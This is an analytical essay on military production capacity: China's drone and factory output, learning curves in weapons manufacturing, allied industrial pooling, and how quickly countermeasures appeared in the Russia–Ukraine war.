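From a rough count of the parts, assembling a billion drones a year looks possible, but it's doubtful that all of them could be made into usable weapons. A quadcopter, the common type of small drone, has four motors, so a billion would need four billion motors. If each carries a 100-watt-hour battery, they would also need 100 gigawatt-hours of batteries. China made more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours of lithium batteries in 2024, so the drones would use up to a tenth of that output, which is well over 1 percent but still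 feasible. Warheads would be harder to supply because, at one kilogram each, they would need a million tonnes of explosive, which phone and car factories can't make, and a billion reliable fuses. The army would also have to move, store and launch 2.7 million drones a day.

The figure of one billion is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many airframes Chinese industry could assemble. The Bloomberg figure is a safer guide to the first months of a war, and output in the second year could plausibly be several times higher. Neither figure covers larger machines, such as long-range attack drones with engines or the seabed drones in the earlier example.

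Even the low figure is far above American production. The Pentagon hopes to buy about 250,000 cheap drones by the end of 2027, which is two weeks of output at the Bloomberg rate. The official responsible for building up the American drone industry acknowledged in July that its output was a fraction of Ukraine's (Reuters, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine pilot interviewed by Bloomberg, thinks the United States would need a million drones a month in a major war.

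China's advantage starts with its civilian market. According to the Hoover Institution, the Chinese company DJI has 76 percent of the world's commercial market for small drones. That means it sells about three times as much as all its competitors combined, although market share doesn't measure production capacity. China also makes more than three quarters of the world's batteries, and Kommersant reports that American drone makers still depend on Chinese batteries, brushless motors and propellers. There is no reliable count of small motor production by country. This gap matters because a shortage of motors would stop a drone production line as surely as a shortage of batteries.

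### Turning civilian plants over to weapons

Civilian manufacturing capacity helps an army only after it has been converted to military production. Suppose a government asks a maker of car parts to produce drone frames. Engineers first redesign the frame so that the plant's existing presses and moulding machines can make it. Toolmakers then cut new moulds, managers find suppliers of motors and radios, and inspectors work out how to detect defective units. Explosives are usually installed at a separate site. Most of this work is unnecessary if the plant already makes something similar. Otherwise, converting it may take longer than building a new plant.

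Drones are among the easier products to manufacture. ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026) describes an approach adopted in Liangping, a district of the Chinese city of Chongqing, which local officials call "car-plane co-origin". The district's economic director, Huang Jun, says it is using car assembly lines and the city's car and motorcycle suppliers to make drones faster and more cheaply. Huang was promoting the district at the time, so his account is better evidence of what China intends than of what it has achieved.

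Some Chinese companies hardly need to convert to military production. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds several products from nominally civilian firms that have few obvious civilian customers. One is a radio link that works over 100 kilometres. Another, from a small company called Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, is a camera module that automatically recognises targets and fits an FPV drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera.

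Electronics plants also convert easily. Technicians can switch the machines that place chips on circuit boards to a new product by loading new reels of parts and a new program, so a line that makes boards for vacuum cleaners can soon make flight controllers. Truck factories can make military trucks with few changes. The United States has some of these advantages too. Asia Times, summarising Feldmann and Keselman, lists American strengths in plastics, motor machining and car cameras, but also shortages of battery and circuit-board capacity that would delay a wartime expansion.

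Even a strong civilian industry can take years to produce complex weapons in large numbers. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941, finished its first complete B-24 in the autumn of 1942 and did not approach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. Ford knew more about mass production than almost any other company, but an aircraft had far more parts than a car, and the Army kept changing the design.

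Modern jet engines are even harder to make. Their turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of the metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal and run cooling channels through it. A car plant has neither the furnaces nor the experienced staff for this. Submarines need machinery quiet enough to avoid sonar detection and thick, high-strength steel hulls with welds that survive repeated deep dives, and yards take years to train people for that work. Advanced missiles need solid-fuel motors. Workers mix the propellant, pour it, let it harden and X-ray it for cracks, in buildings far enough apart that one explosion doesn't cause another. China has specialised plants for all three products, but its millions of phone and car workers add little to those plants' capacity.

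The division isn't fixed, because engineers can design a weapon to suit the factories available. A slow cruise missile with a fibreglass body, a small commercial jet engine and a phone-grade camera needs far fewer special processes than a supersonic one. Good AI may be especially useful for this kind of redesign, and it would help both the leader and the rival use their civilian plants.

The rival's response time includes the time it takes to convert factories. In the earlier example, the rival had six months to build enough decoys to protect its ships. A plant that already makes similar barges or drones could meet that deadline, but one that needs a year of retooling could not. China's civilian industry is therefore most useful for making countermeasures and large numbers of cheap weapons, where existing production lines need few changes. It helps much less with matching the leader's best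 aircraft and submarines.

### Is spare capacity a reserve?

Many Western officials say that China has too much manufacturing capacity, meaning that its factories can make more than they can sell at a profit. Military analysts see a benefit in this because idle lines already have machines, power and trained workers, so the government could use them for military orders without taking anything from consumers. *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion* (Singer and Van Oudenaren, 2025) argues that China's manufacturing capacity would be a huge advantage if a war over Taiwan dragged on.

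Economists more often treat the surplus as a symptom of weak demand. Chinese households save a large part of their income, and local governments keep supporting factories that would otherwise close. Companies then cut prices to keep their production lines busy. Chinese producer prices fell year on year in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025, and the government has campaigned against price wars in industries such as electric cars and solar panels. On this view, many of the factories are a burden because they lose money, put off maintenance and depend on banks to keep renewing their loans. According to Opportimes, the USCC expects Beijing's policies to add to overcapacity and increase exports.

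Chinese officials and state media reject the charge of overcapacity. China Daily quotes a speaker who calls foreign demands for cuts a pretext and says other countries care about their own market share, not capacity. This is partly right, since a country that exports competitively will always have more capacity than its home market needs. The usual measure of idle plant doesn't settle the matter, because official figures show Chinese industry running at about 75 percent of capacity in 2024, only a few points below the American rate.

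The economists' explanation doesn't rule out the military benefit, because a factory can lose money and still produce useful goods. But the benefit depends on which factories are idle. Spare lines for batteries, cars and circuit boards would be useful, while spare cement kilns and solar-panel plants would do little for a navy. Spare capacity matters most before a war or in a limited one, when the government wants weapons without rationing. In an all-out war it can stop civilian production, as the United States did with cars in February 1942, so the total amount of suitable plant matters more than how much of it was idle. A blockade would also make prior idleness matter less, because factories that had lost their export customers would be available for military work.

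### Adding America's allies

The United States would probably not fight China alone, and counting Japan, South Korea and Europe on its side changes the comparison more than any other adjustment. South Korea adds nearly 3 percentage points to the manufacturing shares above. Germany installed just under 25,000 robots in 2025, 41 percent of the European Union's total according to the International Federation of Robotics, which implies about 60,000 for the whole union. Japan installed 36,219 and South Korea 30,000. China delivered about half the world's new merchant ship tonnage in 2023, South Korea a little over a quarter and Japan about 15 percent.

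| Measure | China | United States | United States and allies | China compared with US alone | China compared with US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2025 | 28% | 17% | about 40% | 1.6 times | 0.7 times |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | about 165,000 | 9 times | 2.1 times |
| Merchant tonnage delivered, 2023 | about 50% | about 0.1% | about 45% | hundreds of times | 1.1 times |

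"Europe" means the eurozone in the first row, the European Union in the second and the whole continent in the third, but these differences barely affect the ratios. The allies together make more than China by value, and the enormous shipbuilding gap nearly disappears. They are also ahead in machine tools, since Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and the United States make around half the world's output.

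Batteries and small drones are exceptions. If China makes three quarters of the world's batteries, it makes three times as many as all other countries combined. The allies also buy Chinese parts for their own drones. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (August 2026) describes a reported European Union exemption allowing Ukraine to keep buying drone components from China. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* traces this dependence to decades in which the United States and many of its allies gave up capacity in mining, refining and manufacturing. Adding up the output of drone factories that rely on Chinese motors would overstate what the allies could make in a war with China.

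Pooling also assumes that every ally joins and turns its factories over to the war. Japan is close to Taiwan and hosts American bases, so it might have little choice. South Korea would have to hold back weapons in case North Korea attacked, and European governments might send money and parts while continuing to trade with China. Without Europe, the group has about 25 percent of world manufacturing against China's 28, and China installs more than three times as many robots. Without South Korea and Japan, the allies would lose almost all their shipbuilding.

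Those two countries' shipyards are also within range of Chinese missiles, and much of what they make would have to cross the Pacific or reach the front through contested waters. American law generally bars foreign yards from building the Navy's ships, though the president can make exceptions. In 2023 the Navy was considering Japanese yards for repairs, which would put allied capacity to use sooner than having a Korean yard learn to build an American destroyer. The group could bring the allied total in the table to a long war if its governments had agreed on designs, contracts and shipping beforehand, but so far they have done this for only a few weapons.

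## Does producing more make each weapon cheaper and better?

If making more weapons also made each one cheaper, China's larger output would give it lower unit costs as well as more weapons. Manufacturers have long seen unit costs fall as their total output grows, a pattern economists call the learning curve. A rival that had already made millions of drones could then build more with the same money and workers than a leader that had made thousands. The size of that benefit depends on how steep the curve is for weapons and on whether experience is what lowers the cost.

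### How the curve works

The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published the classic version in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). Its usual modern form is:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)

The exponent b determines how steep the curve is. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so unit cost falls by the same percentage between units 1 and 2 as between units 10,000 and 20,000. If that drop is 20 percent, b is about 0.32. At that rate, a drone maker whose first unit cost $1,000 would make the second for $800, the fourth for $640 and the hundredth for about $227.

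The same arithmetic compares two producers with the same first-unit cost. One that has made 100 times as many drones is about 6.6 doublings ahead, and 0.8 to the power 6.6 is about 0.23, so it pays 23 percent as much per drone. With a flatter curve, it gains much less:

| Cost cut per doubling | Relative cost with 10 times the output | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 71% | 60% |
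| 10% | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 48% | 23% | 11% |

A latecomer to production can narrow the cost gap quickly, because it needs fewer additional units to double its cumulative output. Suppose the AI leader has made 100,000 drones and its rival 10 million, and each doubling cuts unit cost by 20 percent. If each then makes another million, the rival's cumulative output falls from 100 times the leader's to 10 times, and its unit cost goes from 23 percent of the leader's to 48 percent.

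Wright's own claim was narrower than many later uses of it. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, it concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far and left out materials and machinery. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design and ignored improvements from new designs. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was also careful not to call the result a learning curve.

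### Does experience lower the cost?

A company that makes cheap drones will sell more of them, so low cost can cause high output as well as result from it. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a company's own output, such as better machine tools or cheaper chips. If such improvements cut the cost of a drone by 10 percent a year, and a growing market doubled cumulative output every two years, cost would fall 19 percent with each doubling. That is almost exactly the decline on Wright's curve, and it would happen even if nobody in the factory had learned anything from making more drones.

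In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted several formulas to the early years of cost records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and checked how well each formula forecast the later years. Wright's formula did best, but one that used only time did nearly as well, and one that used only annual output was not much worse. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the effects of experience and time very hard to tell apart. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's formula.

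War production offers a better test, because armies order weapons when they need them, whether or not the price has fallen. In 1940 the American authorities had 12 criteria for placing contracts, and price was one of them. By March 1942 they had three, headed by speed of delivery, and price was gone. Output also rose steeply and then fell, so experience and time no longer moved together. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used these records to estimate a cost equation with two sources of improvement:

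cost at time t = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Z is the number of units made so far, b measures the effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost falls with time alone. In one case, a Ford armoured car, monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the hours of work per car kept falling. Experience explains that pattern better than monthly output does.

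Lafond and colleagues found that across 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles, labour hours fell about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, the same as Wright's figure. After they allowed for the time trend, the fall was about 14 percent. Full unit costs, which they had for 523 military products, fell only 7 percent per doubling, or 4 percent after the same adjustment. Overall, experience and the passage of time accounted for roughly equal shares of the savings.

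The lower figures are the better guide to what a weapon costs an army, because they include materials and machines and cover far more than aircraft. At 4 to 7 percent per doubling, a producer with 100 times the output pays between 64 and 78 percent as much per unit. That saving is useful but much smaller than in Wright's case, where the unit cost falls to 23 percent. The wartime figures may be somewhat low, since many contracts repaid manufacturers for whatever they had spent and gave them little reason to economise. Price trends also varied greatly between products, and the price index for the Army's quartermasters, who bought clothing and other common goods, rose.

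### The Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a simple type of wartime freighter, to nearly the same design. The first took about eight months to build, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks. Some of the speedup came from learning on the job, and economists long treated it as a textbook case. But the yards also received cranes, welding equipment and building space while the work was going on.

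Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of that investment. Including it considerably changed the estimated rate of learning, which Lafond and colleagues interpret to mean that most of the rise in labour productivity came from the extra equipment. A state that wants the same improvement therefore has to invest in equipment as well as order more weapons.

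Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the increase by sacrificing quality. Some welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. Higher output can also improve quality by making rare faults easier to notice. A fault that affects one missile in 500 probably won't appear in a batch of 50, but it will affect about 100 missiles in a batch of 50,000. Someone still has to inspect the weapons and stop the line to fix the fault, which is hard when the government is rewarding speed.

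Management also affected how quickly costs fell. A 1945 study of the wartime shipyards, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found that the rate of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Two countries with the same cumulative output could therefore have quite different costs.

### Scale, materials and subsidies

Higher output can make each weapon cheaper even without any learning, because it spreads a plant's fixed costs over more units. If the buildings and machines cost $10 million a month, they add $10,000 to the cost of each missile at 1,000 missiles a month, but only $1,000 at 10,000. This saving disappears as soon as output falls, whereas experience lasts for at least a while. Analysts of military aircraft costs sometimes include both effects. Ahern and Ritschel (2025), for example, combine a learning curve with the production rate. Lafond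 and colleagues found almost no separate effect of monthly output in the wartime records, but most American plants were then running close to capacity, so the records provide little evidence about plants with a lot of unused capacity.

Materials limit the savings further. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts commodities with technologies, whose costs tend to decline with experience or time. An army that orders ten times as much copper, explosive or magnet alloy may well drive the price up. Nagy and colleagues note that more expensive materials helped to raise the cost of solar power for several years, despite its long downward trend. Suppose materials make up half the cost of the first drone and never get cheaper, while the other half falls 20 percent with each doubling of output. The hundredth drone then costs 61 percent as much as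 the first, compared with 23 percent if the whole cost fell at that rate.

Subsidies lower a weapon's price without lowering the cost of making it. If a local government pays $100 towards a drone that sells for $500, the drone still takes $600 worth of labour, parts and machine time to make. Companies can also subsidise their own products. The economist Benkard notes that aircraft makers have to introduce new models at prices below the cost of producing one more plane, because they expect to recover the money once they have moved down the learning curve. Many Chinese manufacturers have cut prices to keep their lines busy, so the price of a Chinese drone is an uncertain guide to what it would cost China to make a million more. In a long war, hours of work and kilograms of material per drone would be better measures than dollars.

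### Factories that forget

Experienced workers leave, suppliers close, and much of what they knew was never written down. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. When Lockheed cut output in the 1970s, each aircraft took more hours to build, which Wright's formula can't explain. The estimates imply that the company lost roughly 40 percent of its accumulated experience each year.

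Forgetting at that rate would change the comparison between the leader and the rival, because decades of past output would matter much less than the last two years. A plant with steady output that loses 4 percent of its experience a month can hold at most about 25 months' worth, however long it has been running. A plant that stopped for two years would keep about 38 percent of its experience, and on a 20 percent curve its first new units would cost 37 percent more than its last old ones. A state that buys missiles in short bursts would therefore keep paying to relearn the same things.

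The evidence for heavy forgetting is mixed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the shipyards forgot much less than earlier research had reported, and perhaps nothing. Lafond and colleagues' equation fitted the data little better when they let experience fade. They cite Mishina's 1999 study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, where productivity stopped growing once Boeing scaled back production, but that result did not hold across their other products. Forgetting is probably worst for complicated machines that a small skilled workforce builds slowly, with layoffs between orders. Combat aircraft and submarines fit that description far better than small drones.

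### From consumer goods to weapons

China's enormous output of phones, cars and commercial drones will lower the cost of weapons only where the work is similar. In a small attack drone, the motors, battery, camera and circuit boards are close to civilian products, but the fuse and warhead are not. Makers of the civilian parts had learned to produce them cheaply long before an army placed an order. Suppose those parts cost $350 and the fuse, warhead and final assembly another $150. Even if a hundredfold increase in military production cut that $150 to $34, the drone would still cost $384, because the civilian parts were already cheap.

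In peacetime, anyone who buys those parts, including the leader in AI, benefits from their makers' experience. *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (Stone, 2026) describes American companies using car chips and oil and gas drilling pipe to deliver weapons sooner and more cheaply. A buyer needs to know how to make a good battery only once it can no longer import one.

Know-how transfers less reliably than parts do. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of 57 types of wartime ship, which found that experience with one type, or at another yard, could help considerably, though the size of the effect depended on the method of measurement. In memory chips, experience with one generation lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases.

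Design changes cause a similar problem within a single factory. Boeing built 134 B-17s before it largely froze the design, then made almost 7,000 with small alterations. The American authorities also protected mass production by sending finished aircraft to separate centres, where mechanics fitted weapons that changed more often than the aircraft did. Drone designs can't stay frozen for so long if they must keep up with new countermeasures.

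Suppose a company has made 100,000 drones on a 20 percent learning curve, and a new radio makes a fifth of the work unfamiliar. If that fifth returns to the start of the curve, the first redesigned drone costs about nine times as much as the last old one. The 1,000th costs 68 percent more than the last old one, and the 10,000th costs 22 percent more. A country making 500,000 drones a month reaches 10,000 in less than a day, while one making 5,000 a month needs two months and may have to change the design again by then. This calculation somewhat overstates the larger producer's advantage, since engineers need time to find a fault however many drones have it, and each of the producer's factories has to learn the change. Still, quick recovery from redesigns may be worth more to the rival than its lower cost on an old design.

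### Can AI replace experience?

Much of what a factory learns is information, such as the fastest order of assembly, which parts jam and how hot a weld should be. AI could find some of this before production starts. Engineers can simulate a production line and remove bottlenecks before building it. Software that reads a machine's sensors can correct a weld or a print as it happens, and AI design software can replace ten bolted parts with one moulded part. Other problems appear only in physical hardware, such as when glue sets badly in humid weather or a supplier changes its battery without telling anyone.

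The benefit is like a head start in production. If simulation teaches as much as building 1,000 units would, and unit cost falls 20 percent each time total output doubles, the first real unit costs 89 percent less than it would without simulation. The thousandth costs 20 percent less, and the millionth costs almost the same as before. AI used this way therefore helps most with new weapons made in small numbers. It also helps both sides, and process control in particular needs data from working machines, and the rival would have more of those machines.

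A better design is harder to offset, because it lowers the cost of every unit until the rival copies it. If the leader's AI halves the first-unit cost, the rival needs 8.6 times as much cumulative output to match the leader's cost on a 20 percent curve. On the 7 percent curve that Lafond and colleagues found for wartime unit costs, before they separated out the effect of time, it would need well over 1,000 times as much. If learning is as weak as those records suggest, a modest improvement in design for manufacture could outweigh a very large advantage in experience. The rival would still have more factories, and so more weapons, but it would have lost much of its advantage in unit cost.

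Flexible machines could also make redesigns cheaper. Suppose a mould for a drone frame costs $200,000 and each frame then costs $5, while a 3D-printed frame costs $45 and needs no mould. Printing is cheaper for runs of fewer than 5,000 frames. A leader that changed its frame every 2,000 drones would spend less by printing, while a rival that made 500,000 identical frames would spend less by using moulds. Engineers are still testing how far this approach extends to whole weapons. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that the company Machina won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS attack drones at remote sites.

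### The 16-week cruise missile

Supporters of AI in weapons manufacturing often cite a small American cruise missile called RAACM. The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*, an opinion article, credits "AI-driven manufacturing" with taking the missile from concept to flight test in 16 weeks. The article also argues that a nation able to surge weapons production in weeks would have a decisive advantage in any conflict.

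The original announcement describes something more limited. Divergent (2025), a Californian 3D-printing company, reported that it had delivered the first fuselages, wings and fins within 10 weeks. Complete test missiles began ground tests within 14 weeks, and a successful flight followed. Divergent made the structure, while another company, CoAspire, supplied the missile's design and ran the project, with suppliers in 26 states and two European countries. The announcement gives no production rate. Navy SBIR (2024), the US Navy's small-business research programme, had already listed RAACM as under contract to the Air Force, so the 16 weeks probably leave out some earlier design work.

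The contracts give a better idea of how long production took. According to the contract database HigherGov, CoAspire received a prototype agreement worth up to $43.6 million in October 2024 for the Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM), an Air Force programme to supply cheap missiles to Ukraine. HigherGov also lists a December 2025 production agreement for up to $221.9 million, which included money to equip a factory. These dates fit the 14 months from first contract to production that an Air Force general cited to the Senate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Missile Program Could Pair with Air Force's Affordable Munitions Push*.

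*MiG-29 and F-16 Interoperable* (Militarnyi, 2025) describes a plan to deliver a trial batch of 10 missiles as early as October 2025, followed by 840 in October 2026, two years after CoAspire's prototype agreement. In November 2026 the Air Force was still looking for contractors to mass-produce ERAM, according to *US Air Force asks industry for new cruise missile for Ukraine* (Peck, 2026). Two years is quick for a cruise missile, but more than six times as long as 16 weeks.

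Divergent's speed is still an advantage in making prototypes. Lockheed Martin took 10 months to get its own low-cost missile from concept to first flight, according to the company's *The CMMT Fast Track to Flight*, though Lockheed Martin and Divergent may have counted from different stages. Divergent and Mach Industries later built a flight-ready prototype of an attack aircraft, Venom, in 71 days. NextGen Defense notes that they saved time by using electronics and software already proven on other aircraft. Divergent promised thousands of Venom airframes a year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Divergent and Mach Industries unveil Venom flight prototype built in 71 days*.

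Divergent is planning a factory that it says could print at least 30,000 missile airframes a year, according to *3D printing company Divergent to produce Tomahawk structure at new factory* (Insinna, 2026). In June 2026 its section of the larger Tomahawk cruise missile was still a prototype, and the company hoped to begin production in the first half of 2027. A missile also needs an engine, guidance and a warhead. CoAspire says in TWZ's *USAF plans to buy 28000 low cost cruise missiles in five years* that it depends on 56 first-tier suppliers, and faster printing won't produce more missiles if one of them can't keep up.

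The European company Destinus is much further down the curve with its Ruta cruise missile. It says it has built more than 1,750 and now makes more cruise missiles in a month than all of Europe made in a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Rugamer, 2026, *Destinus' monthly output tops Europe's pre-war annual cruise missile production*). Destinus has doubled its total output almost eleven times, compared with a little over three times for a company that has built 10 test missiles. On a 20 percent curve, its latest missile would cost about a fifth as much as its tenth. On the 4 to 7 percent curves from wartime unit costs, it would still cost 60 to 75 percent as much.

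## How quickly have countermeasures appeared in Ukraine?

Russia and Ukraine have been countering each other's weapons for nearly five years, so their war is the best evidence of how long a response takes. Most of the figures come from armies, governments and manufacturers that want to look successful. But reporters and researchers have dated enough cases to distinguish when the first working countermeasure appeared from when an army had enough of them to affect the fighting.

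### Satellite-guided weapons against jamming

GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Ukrainian gunners began firing Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, in 2022. *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (Economist, 2023) dates the shell's decline to March 2023, when weeks passed without a confirmed hit. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post put the hit rate above 50 percent early in 2023 and below 10 percent several months later. The lower figure is uncertain because gunners were firing far fewer shells by then and observers missed many of the impacts. But Ukraine gave up on Excalibur that year, and the United States stopped sending it.

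If the hit rate drops from 50 to 10 percent, each hit takes ten shells instead of two. The supplier would have to make five times as many shells to get the same number of hits.

The JDAM-ER, a kit that adds wings and GPS guidance to an ordinary bomb, reached Ukraine in February 2023. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* notes that a Ukrainian spokesperson praised its accuracy in March, and that leaked American documents showed concern about jamming a month later. According to Ukrainian assessments, bombs were soon missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States delivered better guidance systems in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer. The hit rate was lowest in July, though more than 60 percent of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year. In May 2024, the US Air Force ordered seekers that home in on the jammers, according to The Aviationist's *Ukrainian JDAM-ERs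 Will Be Equipped With Home-On GPS Jam Seekers* (2024). That was 15 months after the kit's first use, and the manufacturer still had to build the seekers.

Guided rockets from the American HIMARS launcher stayed effective for longer. Ukraine received its first launchers in June 2022 and used them to force Russia to move its ammunition depots out of range. Euromaidan Press (2023), citing CNN, reported in May that jamming had made the rockets less effective in recent months, and that the Americans had updated the rockets' software as recently as that week. Russia then changed its jamming, and the Americans had to find another fix, according to Defense One's *Russia is jamming US precision weapons in Ukraine, US general says* (2023). A senior American official told The Washington Post that fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

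Jamming did not defeat every guided weapon. Nearly 90 percent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft hit their targets, although that figure covers at most six months, from the bombs' arrival in November 2023 to the end of the assessments in April 2024. Ukraine also asked for M26 rockets, an older unguided type that jamming can't affect.

### FPV drones, jammers and fibre-optic cable

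*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces the contest over small drones through interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. In spring 2022, Ukrainian troops used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns. Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas. FPV attack drones followed in early 2023. That year, jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a vehicle or soldier could carry.

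RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front (Unmanned Airspace, *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*). The Kyiv Independent reports that both armies spent heavily on jammers to protect vehicles in 2024, just as a drone appeared that made those jammers useless.

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam or detect. The cable also makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Ukrainians experimented with the idea from 2022 but struggled to expand production, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Kyiv at first saw no need for them, and dates the first Russian use to spring 2024. Russian sources give 13 August 2024, in Russia's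 Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). The head of the Russian manufacturer told the state news agency TASS that after almost 1,000 uses the cable was breaking in only one or two launches out of ten. Russia increased production from November.

In March 2025 the trade publication Photonics Online (2025) reported that neither army had an effective countermeasure to fibre-optic drones, though both were trying nets, shotguns and gun turrets. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian regional official said in August that crews were hanging nets over main roads in Donetsk region, while fibre-optic drones still made it hard to supply Kostyantynivka and Pokrovsk. That month DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) described Ukrainian brigades using their own fibre-optic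 drones.

A year after the fighting in Kursk began, Ukraine had a partial defence and a copy of a weapon that its own engineers had tried first. Nets over roads are a very simple countermeasure, so most of the delay came from deciding to build enough of them and putting them up. Meanwhile, the drones' range had grown from the usual 10 to 25 kilometres to a reported 50 or even 65, so the Ukrainians had much more road to cover.

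### Software that steers the last stretch

A drone with AI terminal guidance does not need a radio link at the end of its flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software follows it in the camera image and steers the drone into it even if a jammer cuts the connection. Kostiuk and colleagues report that more drones carried simple software of this kind in 2024. Even modest algorithms raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions, compared with flying by hand. They also describe narrow uses in which the software tracks targets and corrects routes while people decide what to attack. Ukrainian units usually flew three to eight drones together, because unreliable software and communications made large autonomous swarms impractical.

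The Reset's *Drone Wars* reports that half of Ukraine's 2025 drone purchases were meant to have some AI guidance, up from less than 1 percent. It also estimates that only about 30 percent of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences. The first figure reflects planned purchases and the second covers Ukrainian drones in general, so neither measures how often AI-guided drones succeed.

The best results may be in air defence. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine's interceptor drones carry cameras and small computers that guide them through the final approach. Operators only have to launch them towards the target, which makes hits more likely and training easier.

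Ukraine has also used AI on drones that attack supply vehicles well behind the front, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that analysts identified 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on such vehicles in May 2026, when Russia suffered its first net loss of territory in years. The Russian advance had slowed as the campaign grew. This is encouraging evidence that the drones work, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of longer range, better targeting or Russian exhaustion.

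Nobody has reported a date on which Russia found a specific countermeasure to terminal guidance. Jamming the pilot's link no longer stops drones with terminal guidance, so defenders have to block the camera's view or destroy the drone. Kostiuk and colleagues find that both fibre-optic and autonomous drones pushed the armies back towards physical defences. This is fairly good news for a state with weaker AI, because it can make nets, guns and interceptors in bulk without matching its rival's software.

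### Shahed drones and their antennas

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian propeller drone that carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms over hundreds of kilometres. Ukrainian forces recovered the first wreck in September 2022, and Russia now builds the drone as the Geran-2. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* uses recovered wreckage to date many of the changes to the drone.

Ukraine jammed the drone's satellite navigation, and Russia responded with receivers that have more antenna elements. A receiver with four elements can cancel interference from three directions, and one with eight from seven. Russia fitted its own four-element model in mid-2023. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, and an apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a faulty arrangement of elements in a newer antenna. A better eight-element design, made in China,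 was in use by January 2025. Sixteen-element versions followed in March and June, and another Russian model by the end of the year.

Russia therefore needed about eight months to fix the May 2024 problem, and afterwards changed the hardware every two to six months. Its factories took much longer to adopt an entirely new feature. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail fin, probably to report where air defences had shot it down. Almost all Gerans carried one by June 2025, 19 months later. A radio that lets the drones relay signals to each other spread faster. It first appeared in summer 2025 and was in every series by early 2026.

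The changes to the production drone that can be dated took months, and the change to its modem took more than a year and a half. CSIS concludes that battlefield feedback drives production decisions "at a cadence measured in weeks rather than years", and individual experiments may well move that fast.

### Interceptors and the switch to jets

Ukraine shot down Shaheds with missiles, guns and aircraft from the beginning, but missiles cost far more than the drones. Small interceptor drones were a cheaper alternative. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they proved effective in combat in 2025 and began to work at scale in 2026. Interceptor flights rose almost 55 percent between February and March. By May, more than three and a half years after the first Shahed attack, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types.

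Russian launches fell after May, which Harasym and colleagues take as proof that Ukraine had gained the advantage. CSIS suggests launches may have fallen because Russia had cut production while it converted its lines to new jet-powered models. Both explanations could be true, since the interceptors gave Russia a reason to convert.

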